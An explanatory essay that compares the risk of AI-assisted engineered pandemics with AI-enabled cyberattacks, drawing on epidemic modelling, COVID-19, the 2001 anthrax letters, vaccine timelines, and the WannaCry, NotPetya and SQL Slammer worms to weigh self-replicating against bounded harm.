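# Engineered pandemics and AI-enabled cyberattacks: self-replicating and bounded harm compared

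## What is being compared, and the argument for ranking pandemics first

Much of the discussion about how people could use artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe concerns two threats. In an engineered pandemic, someone uses AI to help produce a contagious pathogen and releases it. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, someone uses AI to break into computers, and then steals from them, holds them to ransom or shuts down the hospitals, banks and power companies that depend on them. People who fear both usually expect far more deaths from the pandemic. Their usual reason is that a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after a single release, while defenders can patch, repair and contain most damage to computers. This argument combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

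Many of the people who build AI rank pandemics first. Axios' news column *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that almost every AI leader its writers asked in private had the same top worry: a pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter on AI-derived bioweapons. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on such weapons, as Stanciuc reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI* (2026). The column's account of private conversations is decent evidence of what AI leaders believe, but weak evidence about the risk itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the largest recent survey, does not settle the matter either. Its 272 experts rated a category of "dangerous capabilities"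 that combines weapons development with cyber-offence, deception and persuasion, so readers cannot tell from the ratings which of the two harms the experts fear more.

### Terms

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls it *misuse* when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The AI system may work exactly as its makers designed it. The paper contrasts this with misalignment, in which the system pursues goals that nobody intended.

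*Uplift* is how much using AI increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. It depends on what that person could have done without AI, for instance with a search engine. Grey and Segerie report that a US commission on biotechnology saw no meaningful increase in bioweapon risk over existing sources of information as of late 2024. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. How much a doubling matters depends on the starting probability, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance raises it only to two in a million.

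Uplift changes how likely an attack is to succeed, but ranking the threats also requires an estimate of how much harm would follow. *Expected harm* combines the two by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its size and adding the results. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of ten million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, far more than a common kind of attack that is certain to kill a hundred people every year.

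*Self-replicating harm* is harm that reaches new victims without further work by the attacker, because the agent copies itself. For diseases, the standard measure is the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. If R stays at 2, one case leads to two more, those two lead to four, and after twenty rounds of transmission about two million people have caught the disease. If R stays at 0.8, each round is smaller than the last on average, and the outbreak ends after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first. The attacker must then release the pathogen again to infect more people. This outbreak is an example of *bounded harm*, which either stops growing unless the attacker acts again or soon meets a limit, such as a patch or the edge of one network.

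In computing, an *exploit* is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner does not intend. A *patch* is a software change that removes the flaw on every machine where it is installed. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, so it has an R, as influenza does, but with machines in place of people. *Ransomware* is malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment.

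### The argument as its proponents make it

The core of the argument is older than today's AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that engineered organisms, robots and nanobots, unlike bombs, can make more of themselves. Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that programs can do this too. But he wrote that runaway replication on a network at worst disables a machine or takes down a service, while in the physical world it could do far more damage. His case therefore rested on both replication and what the copies could do to a body.

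More recent writers have applied the point to weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that biological agents differ from other weapons of mass destruction because a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster. Grey and Segerie put engineered pathogens in a different class of threat for the same reason, and add cost as a second reason. They cite an estimate that developing a new virus might cost about $100,000, while a vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion. The time a vaccine takes probably matters more than its cost, since $1 billion is small compared with the damage of a pandemic.

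Amodei's version of the argument centres on time. Pathogens spread unaided, Amodei argues, while people must very quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment across large populations. They rarely manage it, so much of the damage comes before the response. Amodei gives two reasons for focusing on biology rather than cyberattacks. The first is that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and certainly would not kill on the scale of biological attacks. The second is that there is at least some hope that software defence could keep up with AI-assisted attack, given enough investment.

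The ranking is based on the size of the worst outcomes, not on how often attacks occur. Amodei puts the worst outcomes for biology at "potentially in the millions or more", but the essay's comparison gives no corresponding figure for cyberattacks. He notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, at large scale and for state espionage, and treats a major biological attack as something still to come.

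Contagion may also make an attack less likely. Amodei thinks the best objection to worrying about engineered pandemics is that few people who want to kill would choose this method, because a contagious agent could well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and takes months of patience to prepare. He replies that motives change, that ideologically driven terrorists do show patience, and that a single attacker with the means and the wish to kill as many people as possible would be enough. This reply does not show that an attack is likely, but it works if the worst case is bad enough to outweigh a very low probability.

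*Catastrophic AI misuse*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that even the most damaging cyberattacks on whole societies would not come near human extinction. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would not come near it either, so this claim alone cannot rank the two harms at any lower level. 80,000 Hours also allows for an indirect route, in which attackers hack their way to information for a bioweapon or trigger the release of nuclear weapons. It seems most sensible to count those deaths under the weapon that kills, and to treat hacking as one of the things that make its use more likely. A low death toll for cyberattacks would then partly reflect how the deaths were counted.

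### Four claims inside one argument

An attack's death toll is the number of people or systems it affects multiplied by the deaths per person or system. Three of the four claims behind the ranking, those about replication, repairability and geographic reach, concern how many people or systems are affected. The fourth concerns the deaths per person or system.

The replication claim is that a pathogen keeps spreading by itself after one successful attack, while a cyberattack does not. This is false of biology and software in general, since computer worms also spread by themselves and many pathogens do not pass between people, so the claim has to be about particular pathogens and cyberattacks.

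The repairability argument is that people can fix software faster and more completely than they can protect bodies. A fix must exist and must reach everyone who needs it, and Shevlane and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that software usually does well on both counts. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and many machines install it automatically over the internet. They contrast this with viruses such as HIV, for which there is no vaccine. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a review of crimes that combine computing and biology, states that nobody can patch a biological agent once it is loose, and that there is no easy way to patch the people it infects. Millett (2024) adds in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* that computer users can choose a different operating system,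 but human beings have no such choice.

The weak point is the second part, getting the fix to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that self-replication sets biology apart, but they do not accept that software is easy to defend where it matters most. Web browsers get frequent updates, but the software that runs power and water systems may go without a patch for years or decades because operators cannot interrupt the service, the developer has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. They conclude that attackers have the advantage in both fields. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds the example of hardware flaws, where a fix may slow the machine so much that its owner does not want it. The paper leaves open whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. Attackers probably gain more if AI makes undiscovered flaws plentiful, but the advantage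 may return to defenders if AI can one day write provably secure software.

Within months, new evidence challenged Amodei's hope for defence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier AI poses real risks to cybersecurity, with possible disruption of finance and critical infrastructure, and that biological risks "may soon follow". The cyber risk arrived first, although Amodei had ranked it lower. This is consistent with his ranking, which was by size, but it makes the claim that cyber damage can be repaired the one most in need of fresh evidence.

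Software can do harm across the world without replicating if enough organisations depend on the same product. Grey and Segerie recount how a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally stopped flights, led hospitals to cancel surgery and kept banks from processing transactions, at a cost of more than $5 billion. CrowdStrike had sent the same update to a great many customers, so it caused this damage without copying itself. This is a counterexample to the argument from geographic reach, which holds that a pathogen travels wherever people do, while damage to computers stops at the edge of a network.

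The remaining factor is deaths per affected person or system, which gets the least attention and may matter most. To use invented numbers, a disease that infects a billion people and kills one in every thousand of them causes a million deaths. A cyberattack that disabled ten million computers would have to cause one death for every ten computers to match it. Most computers have nobody's life depending on them, but some do, especially in hospitals, and a long power cut could put many more lives at risk. Whether cyberattacks could ever rival pandemics therefore depends much more on what the affected computers keep running than on how many computers are affected.

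### Biological does not mean contagious

Both biological and cyber harms can be either self-replicating or bounded, though people often discuss "bio" and "cyber" as if the first word implied contagion and the second ruled it out.

| | Self-replicating | Bounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological** | COVID-19, which passes from person to person | The anthrax letters of 2001, which harmed only people whom the spores reached |
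| **Digital** | Computer worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya | Ransomware that criminals install in one hospital network at a time |

The table includes COVID-19 as a well-measured pandemic, not as an example of an attack. The qualifying words in the ransomware entry are necessary because some worms have carried ransomware.

The right-hand column matters because actual biological attacks have tended to fall there. Amodei notes that the anthrax attacks used no contagious agent, and thinks contagious agents were beyond the abilities of even the skilled people who carry out such attacks. Careful analysts treat contagious and non-contagious agents separately. For example, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and leaves anthrax and state programmes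 to separate study. An estimate for epidemics is of little use for assessing anthrax, and the argument from replication is no reason to rank a non-contagious biological attack above a cyberattack.

Worms are another test of the argument, because they replicate but rarely kill. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy within months, arguing in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that computer viruses were a new kind of self-replicating entity and that the defences against them had worked. He put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks, but gave no source for the figure, and the worms in the table came years later. Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses are seldom deadly, and argued that this is why people release them freely and defend against them half-heartedly. He expected a vastly more intense response to a replicator that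 could kill on a large scale. Amodei's main disagreement with him is over whether that response would be enough, since Amodei doubts that even a great effort would arrive in time.

Every harm has a limit, even if that limit is the whole population. As people recover with immunity or die, each infected person meets fewer people who can still catch the disease, and R falls. If R starts at 2, new infections begin to decline once half the population has had the disease. In the simplest model, where people mix at random and nobody changes their behaviour, the epidemic ends after infecting about 80% of the population. For a new pathogen, that population is all of humanity, and vaccination can lower the limit only as fast as people can make and deliver doses. A worm also runs out of vulnerable machines, and defenders may be able to lower that limit within days if a patch exists and owners install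 it.

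## COVID-19 and the 2001 anthrax letters: what contagion adds

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. In 2019, a new coronavirus began to spread from person to person in China, and by the end of 2023 the pandemic had caused about 22 million deaths. Anthrax was much deadlier for those who caught it, but it killed so few people in large part because patients do not pass it on.

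### How an epidemic grows, and why it stops

Epidemiologists count an outbreak in generations. The first case is generation zero, and each later generation is R times the size of the one before. At R = 2.5, one case leads to an average of 2.5 cases in the first generation, 6.25 in the second, and about 9,500 in the tenth. At R = 1.5, the tenth generation has about 58.

A reproduction number of 2.5 is reasonable for COVID-19 before people took precautions. The British government's advisers used 2.2 in February 2020, and a review of published estimates that November gave about 2.9, according to Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*. The lower figure came from an assumption that cases doubled every five days. At that rate, a government that waits thirty days has 64 times as many cases to deal with.

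No outbreak can keep growing at this rate, because at R = 2.5 the twenty-fifth generation would contain nearly nine billion people, more than the world's population. Long before then, R falls because so many people have already had the disease. From a starting value of 2.5, it reaches 1 once 60% have had it, and new infections begin to decline. The epidemic continues past that point because many people are still infectious and go on to infect others.

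A short argument gives z, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. Suppose that each person who catches it has infectious contact with R others, chosen at random. The average person then receives R × z such contacts over the whole epidemic. Some people receive several and some receive none. If the contacts fall at random, the share with none is exp(−R z), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The people with no infectious contact are the ones who escape, so 1 − z = exp(−R z), or

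z = 1 − exp(−R z)

Since z appears on both sides of the equation, the simplest way to solve it is to try values until the sides agree. If R = 1.5 and z = 0.58, then R z is 0.87, exp(−0.87) is about 0.42, and the right-hand side is about 0.58, which matches z. The same method gives z = 0.89 for R = 2.5, so an epidemic infects about 58% of the population at R = 1.5 and about 89% at R = 2.5. The two epidemics differ more at their peaks. By Gog and Hollingsworth's formula, the largest share of people infectious at one time is 6% at R = 1.5 and 23% at R = 2.5, so hospitals would face nearly four times as many patients at the peak of the larger epidemic.

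Whether R is above 1 matters far more than how far above it is. At R = 0.8 an outbreak soon dies out, while at R = 1.5 it infects more than four billion people. Raising R from 1.5 to 2.5 increases that number by only about half. Once R is above 1, the death toll depends more on the share of patients who die than on R, and that share can differ a thousandfold between diseases.

Precautions that cut transmission by 40% lower R from 2.5 to 1.5, which reduces the total infected from 89% to 58% of the population, provided people keep them up until the epidemic is over. A cut of 60% or more stops the epidemic from growing.

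### What the simple model leaves out

In the model, everyone mixes evenly, everyone who recovers is permanently immune, and chance plays no role. Gog and Hollingsworth admit that some of these assumptions are plainly wrong for COVID-19, but defend the model as a benchmark for more elaborate ones.

Luck affects an outbreak most at the start. Each patient infects 2.5 others on average, but the number varies greatly between patients. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* found that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of transmission. The first patient is probably not among that 10%, and the outbreak may then stop at once. In the simulations in *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, nearly 78% of introductions of the virus died out, after about two infections on average and usually without anyone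 being hospitalized. Even the outbreak that became the pandemic began slowly. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* estimates that about four people were infected on 17 November 2019 and nine on 1 December.

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* (Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to calculate the chance that a single case starts an epidemic. If all patients are about equally infectious and R = 2.5, the chance is 89%. (The equation is the same as the one for z.) If a few patients cause most of the transmission, as with COVID-19, the chance falls to about 20%. The outbreaks that survive tend to grow unusually fast at first, because a superspreading event probably started them. *Multi-scale modelling reveals that early super-spreader events are a likely contributor* finds that a new variant is unlikely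 to die out once about 100 people have it.

The usual claim that a contagious pathogen needs only one success is true of an established outbreak, but not of every introduction.

People also change their behaviour. They stay at home when deaths rise and go out again when deaths fall, so R moves up and down and the epidemic comes in waves. Partial efforts prevent fewer infections than one might expect, because many of the people they protect catch the disease from somebody else. Roberts and colleagues calculate that, after subtracting those people, a patient who isolates completely prevents about 0.4 infections when R = 2.5 and nearly ten when R = 1.1. The number is higher at R = 1.1 because there are far fewer other routes by which the same people could catch the disease. Each person's caution therefore prevents the most infections when nearly everyone else is cautious too, which is a problem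 for any defence that relies on volunteers.

Finally, immunity fades, so vaccinated and recovered people gradually become susceptible again, and new variants get past some of the immunity that remains. The 89% ceiling therefore applies only to a single wave of an unchanging virus. People could catch COVID-19 twice, and it was still killing large numbers of people three years after it appeared.

### The toll of COVID-19

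Nobody knows exactly how many people the pandemic killed. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, but many victims never took a test, and many countries record causes of death poorly or not at all. Statisticians therefore estimate *excess deaths*, the deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. In *World Health Statistics 2026*, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, about three times the reported number.

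Excess deaths include both people the virus killed directly and people who died because a hospital was full or had cancelled their treatment. They can be fairly compared with deaths from cyberattacks, since a cyberattack on a hospital also kills indirectly.

The figure depends heavily on modelling. Of the roughly 61 million people who died in 2023, WHO received cause-of-death information for only about 21 million. WHO's previous estimate, in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) from PAHO, its office for the Americas, covered only 2020 and 2021 and ranged from 13.3 to 16.6 million. Our World in Data's *17 key charts to understand the COVID-19 pandemic* gives around 27 million deaths over a longer period, up to August 2024. A reasonable estimate of the toll is 20 to 30 million.

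The timing of these deaths bears on whether medicine can do for a pandemic what a patch does for software. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) dates the first vaccination outside a trial to 8 December 2020. WHO estimates that deaths in 2020 were 6.2% above the expected level, which works out to about 3.6 million extra deaths. Only about a sixth of the four-year toll therefore came before a vaccine was available.

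The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths. When reported deaths passed two million that January, the Associated Press noted that millions of people in rich countries had already had a vaccine dose, while vaccination elsewhere had hardly begun. Half of the world's population had not received a dose until late in the year. By then, about 13 million people had died according to WHO's figures, or 18 million according to the estimates that Watson and colleagues used. In December 2021, 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with under 4% in low-income countries.

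The economic cost is even less certain. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that the world would lose $13.8 trillion of output by 2024, as A.Moneim (2022) reported in *Global output loss from COVID-19 to hit $13.8 tln by 2024*. The Center for Global Development's *Avoiding Trillion-Dollar Delays* gives the same number as an estimate of the pandemic's actual cost, with nearly two-thirds of it falling on low- and middle-income countries. That would leave at most about $5 trillion for the United States. Yet an analysis in Fortune (2023) put the US loss alone at about $14 trillion from 2020 to 2023, the difference between actual output of $103 trillion and the estimated $117 trillion that the country would otherwise have produced.

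These estimates cannot all be right if they define loss the same way. Most of the disagreement is probably about how fast economies would have grown without the pandemic, which nobody can observe. The evidence supports a loss of more than ten trillion dollars, but not a much more precise figure.

### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax attacks are unusually well documented. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) describes 22 cases. Five of the eleven people who had inhaled spores died, while all eleven with skin infections survived. Investigators recovered four envelopes from two mailings, postmarked 18 September and 9 October.

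The anthrax letters harmed people the attacker had not written to. None of the senators' staff fell ill, but two postal workers died, as did a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut who had no known contact with any of the letters. Investigators suspect that ordinary mail picked up spores from one of the letters in a sorting centre. They found spores on an envelope delivered to an address four miles from her home.

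The postal system spread the spores, but their supply was fixed, so fewer were passed on at each step. After the October letters, another 85 million items of mail passed through the affected postal centres in New Jersey and Washington, but hospitals monitoring a population of 10.5 million in the surrounding areas found no further cases. An infected person, by contrast, produces new virus, so the thousandth patient can be as infectious as the first.

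Slow detection also did less damage than it would have with a contagious disease. The first patient fell ill on 22 September, and a laboratory identified anthrax on 3 October, which alerted the country. All nine people in the first group of cases had symptoms by then. If the disease had been contagious and cases had doubled every five days, the outbreak would have grown to more than four times its size in those eleven days. With anthrax, the delay postponed treatment for people who had already breathed in or touched the spores, and it left the country unprepared for the second mailing.

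The attack was bounded because anthrax is not contagious and the attacker had to supply every spore. The toll was also low partly because there were few letters and an effective drug. About 32,000 people began taking antibiotics, and health officials recommended a full sixty-day course for about 10,300 of them. No more cases appeared at the sites where exposed people took the drugs. Jernigan and colleagues think the treatment almost certainly prevented illness among the Senate staff, and that more letters would probably have caused many more cases.

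### What contagion explains

The 2001 anthrax letters killed 23% of the people known to have been infected. If half of humanity had caught COVID-19 by the end of 2023, which is probably an underestimate, the disease killed about 0.6% of those infected. On that assumption, anthrax was about forty times as deadly per patient, but COVID-19 caused over four million times as many deaths because it infected far more people.

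Anthrax is biological, but it does not spread from person to person, so an attacker who wants twice as many victims needs roughly twice as many letters. Similarly, a criminal who wants to hold twice as many hospitals to ransom must break into twice as many. Bounded harm can still be serious. When a Soviet weapons laboratory accidentally released anthrax in 1979, about 60 people died, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*.

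A contagious disease doesn't necessarily cause a pandemic. For that, R has to stay above 1 among the people the disease reaches. According to the same article, Japan's Unit 731 used plague and cholera against people in China during the Second World War and killed thousands, possibly many more. Neither disease caused a pandemic, though both can spread. Perhaps the best evidence that people could start a pandemic is the influenza strain that appeared in 1977, probably by accident. It closely matched a strain from 1950, as if it had been frozen since then, and a faulty vaccine trial may have released it.

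Some specialists think contagious viruses get too much attention. They include Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity at a British think tank. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Hersman and Nelson argue that AI companies and their advisers concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect non-contagious agents, chemical weapons and explosives. The technical steps differ from one weapon to another, they write, so testing whether an AI model could help someone cause a pandemic reveals little about whether it could help with a chemical attack.

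Al Mauroni, who writes about policy on such weapons, has helped to circulate this objection by quoting Hersman and Nelson at length in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He also questions whether AI-assisted bioterrorism is a serious prospect at all. He argues that AI cannot remove every practical obstacle, that an angry loner can buy a rifle instead, and that states that want biological weapons already have older ones that work. He would rather spend the money on natural pandemics, which he considers much more probable.

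Those who put pandemics first reply that a pandemic can kill far more people. Amodei worries that AI could give attackers the ability to use contagious agents, which past attackers lacked. It would take more than four million attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters, or more than two thousand attacks that each killed 10,000 people, to kill as many people as COVID-19 did. A deliberate pandemic of that size would therefore have to be more than two thousand times less likely than a non-contagious attack that killed 10,000 people before its expected death toll was lower. Mauroni may think it is that unlikely, but only estimates of probability can settle the point.

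This reply doesn't answer Hersman and Nelson's narrower complaint. They want tests for the other weapons as well, and someone who accepts that a pandemic would be worse can agree with them. Mauroni, who prefers spending on natural pandemics, also concedes much of the argument, since he too expects the largest losses from a disease that spreads.

### Can people patch biology?

After the 2001 anthrax letters, antibiotics worked rather like a software patch. The drugs already existed, and officials could work out who had probably been near the spores and protect them with a course of pills. A new contagious virus is harder to counter because someone has to invent the remedy and almost everyone alive may need it.

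The COVID-19 vaccines are the best case so far. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and the first dose outside a trial was given 332 days later. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year, or 63% of those that would otherwise have occurred. Their lower estimate, which uses only the deaths that countries reported, is 14.4 million. For both estimates, they assumed that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Many would have been more careful, so vaccination probably saved fewer lives than estimated, though still a very large number.

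Unlike a software patch, a vaccine wears off and has to be updated for new variants. By December 2021 people were already queuing for boosters, although only 4.3% of the world's population had received one.

Governments want the next vaccine much sooner. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries took up in 2021, aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. According to the RAND scientist Junaid Nabi, whom Mauroni quotes, the 2022 US National Biodefense Strategy set the same target for vaccines, with targets of 30 days for a test and 90 days for finding existing drugs that help.

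If cases double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. A vaccine that took that long would arrive in time only if people had held R close to 1 by other means until then, but it would still be well worth having. If the first COVID-19 dose had come on day 100 and the rest had followed at the pace they actually did, half the world would have had a dose by about April 2021 instead of the end of that year.

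That calculation assumes that factories and buyers could have moved just as fast, and in 2020 this was the weaker part of the effort. The Center for Global Development attributes the weakness to a lack of ready money at the outset and to having no way to buy for all countries at once. Watson and colleagues estimate that low-income countries could have avoided a further 45% of their deaths if each had met the global vaccine-sharing programme's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021. Many of the poorest countries missed that target. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center urges the US government to secure mRNA vaccine manufacturing capacity through partnerships with companies, which suggests that its researchers do not think the capacity is secure yet.

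Early detection leaves more time for every other response. If an outbreak doubles every five days, finding it five days sooner means finding it at half the size. But there is a limit to how early an outbreak can be detected. On 1 December 2019, even a perfect system would have had to find nine people, most of whom probably seemed to have a cold, in a province of nearly sixty million. One promising method reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample, so doctors need not guess which germ to test for. The Belfer Center report recommends that regulators standardise and approve such tests, so they were evidently not yet routine in the United States. Nabi objects that American surveillance relies on samples from clinics and looks for natural variants of known diseases, which may not be the right way to find an engineered one.

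Cleaner air might help most against a pathogen that nobody has identified. Far-UVC lamps emit a band of ultraviolet light that kills or disables airborne microbes and barely penetrates human skin. Using them doesn't require identifying the germ or getting cooperation from the people in the room. Their benefit would depend on how much they lower R, and at R = 2.5 all precautions together have to prevent 60% of transmission to stop an outbreak. Lamps in schools and offices would not stop people from infecting their families at home. In January 2026 Amodei still listed this technology under research and development, alongside better protective equipment.

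By August 2026 people close to American biodefence disagreed about how ready the country was. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* described a "hollowed-out" public health sector, but quoted a former senior health official who thought that AI and biotechnology gave the country a better chance than in 2020. The US health department said it remained fully equipped, citing its response to Ebola in Africa and to a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. Neither disease spreads nearly as easily as COVID-19, so success against them is weak evidence of readiness for a disease that does. In July Google DeepMind had announced a programme to help prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. According to 80,000 Hours, US spending on biodefence rose from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, a modest increase given the trillions lost to COVID-19.

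COVID-19 only partly supports Amodei's doubts about responding in time. Most of the deaths came after the vaccine existed, while governments and companies were still distributing it. The death toll in 2020 was also low in large part because people stayed at home, at enormous cost. Although the response came late, it prevented more deaths in 2021 than the virus caused. The same response would have done much less against a faster or deadlier disease, and Amodei's pessimism about that case seems justified.

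### Worse than COVID-19

COVID-19 was not especially deadly by the standards of past pandemics. It killed about 0.3% of the world's population, while 80,000 Hours puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million people, or 2.5% to 5% of everyone then alive. The organisation also notes that evolution does not select viruses for how many people they kill, but a person might try to. It sees no obvious upper limit on what a capable group could eventually make, although this argument rests on possibility and has no example to support it.

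In a widely reported exercise in February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and the Munich Security Conference asked senior leaders to respond to an imaginary pandemic. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, reports that extremists in the scenario had used AI to engineer a virus, which infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million. The organisers invented these numbers, so they are not evidence of what would happen or how likely it is. They are not extreme, though. One person in ten catches the disease, whereas in the simple model more than half would do so even at R = 1.5, and the deaths are a much smaller share of the population than in the 1918 pandemic. The scenario is severe because about 7% of those infected die. The technical and counter-terrorism experts involved considered it plausible and wanted action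 soon, including support for research on safeguards and for government institutes working on them.

Mirror bacteria are the most extreme proposal. The molecules of life can take left- or right-handed forms, but the DNA of every known organism is right-handed, and proteins are made of left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to eat it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

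An ordinary epidemic stops when it runs short of people to infect. A bacterium that could multiply in soil and water would not have this limit, because it could reach people without passing from one to another. R between people would therefore no longer determine how many it harmed.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and nobody knows how one would behave outside a laboratory. 80,000 Hours says it might become possible to make one in less than a decade. Amodei quotes the scientists' own report as giving "the next one to few decades" and stresses that both the creation of mirror bacteria and their effects are uncertain. He also suggests that an AI much more capable than any in January 2026 could bring the date forward. The scientists' warning carries some weight because many of them had been working towards mirror bacteria themselves. They recommend that researchers avoid the work unless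 someone shows that it is safe, because they expect the harm to be extremely hard to contain.

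## WannaCry and NotPetya: software that spreads by itself

In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. Six weeks later another worm, NotPetya, infected perhaps 670,000. Each infected computer attacked others, so the attackers did not have to break into the machines one at a time. The two attacks are the strongest evidence against the claim that damage to computers does not replicate.

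### A stolen exploit

Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed by 2012. It used a flaw in an old Windows file-sharing feature to give the attacker complete control of a machine, without the victim having to click on anything. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that the NSA used EternalBlue for surveillance for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then stole it, along with other NSA tools.

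The NSA warned Microsoft about the vulnerability early in 2017, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. WannaCry followed on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June, 59 and 105 days after the patch. About 400 million computers had been vulnerable before the patch, and many of their owners put off installing it. Most of the computers WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which the patch was already available.

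### WannaCry and its kill switch

Once WannaCry had infected a computer, it looked for other vulnerable machines on the same network and at random internet addresses, and copied itself to any it found. It also encrypted the victim's files and displayed a ransom demand. The US government has charged three North Koreans with creating it.

One reconstruction of the attack suggests that infections doubled about every 1.2 hours, 100 times as fast as COVID-19 if its cases doubled every five days. At that rate, one infected computer would lead to only about 57 after seven hours. WannaCry must therefore have started from several thousand machines or spread much faster at first, so the 1.2-hour figure is at best a rough guide to how the worm would have continued to spread.

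The WannaCry attack was short because its code contained a kill switch. Before encrypting a computer's files, the program tried to reach a gibberish web address, and it left the files alone if the site existed. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address for a small fee about seven hours into the attack. Most infected machines then reached the site and stopped, but a few carried on encrypting, in some cases because a firewall blocked the site. The security company Kryptos Logic claims that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections, but that figure includes repeat infections of the same machine.

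Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the kill switch was there. Hutchins thinks the code shows signs that the worm got out before it was finished. The group may also have wanted some control over how far it spread. Whatever the reason, defenders stopped WannaCry so quickly partly because the group had made a mistake.

WannaCry also failed to make much money. The attackers could not tell which victims had paid, and their accounts received only about $250,000. By contrast, North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a single targeted attack. Criminals have good reasons to prefer targeted attacks, since a worm attracts police attention worldwide and means negotiating with thousands of victims over small sums.

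### NotPetya spreads beyond Ukraine

Russian hackers created NotPetya to damage Ukraine. They tampered with M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by about 80% of Ukrainian firms, to get the worm into many companies at once. The worm then replicated itself within each company's network, but its spread beyond that network was bounded because it could reach a new organisation only through M.E.Doc or an existing connection between networks.

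NotPetya could infect even patched computers, because it collected passwords from the memory of machines it had already infected and used them to log in to others. One unpatched computer could therefore expose a whole network. The worm infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. The post office lost 70%, even though staff tried to shut the machines down once they discovered the attack.

NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine through companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and the worm spread from that computer through its worldwide network. FedEx and the drug company Merck also suffered large losses, and the worm hit many companies in Russia itself. It displayed a ransom demand, probably as a disguise, since nobody could decrypt the files.

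Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one server in Ghana kept a usable copy because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack. A Ukrainian official said that NotPetya had hit about a tenth of the country's computers and that half of those were beyond repair. That claim is hard to check, as is the global figure of 670,000 infections, which is based on one anonymous security expert's estimate for Ukraine.

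### Earlier worms

Worms are nearly as old as the internet. Robert Tappan Morris released one in 1988. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* describes it as an internet-wide disaster that helped show the need for security norms and laws.

SQL Slammer, released in 2003, may be the fastest-spreading worm on record. It infected 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines altogether. Growing from one machine to 67,500 (90% of 75,000) takes about sixteen doublings, or one every 37 seconds on average. The early doublings must have been faster, because a worm slows down as it runs out of new targets. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Slammer carried no destructive code and did its damage by clogging networks with traffic.

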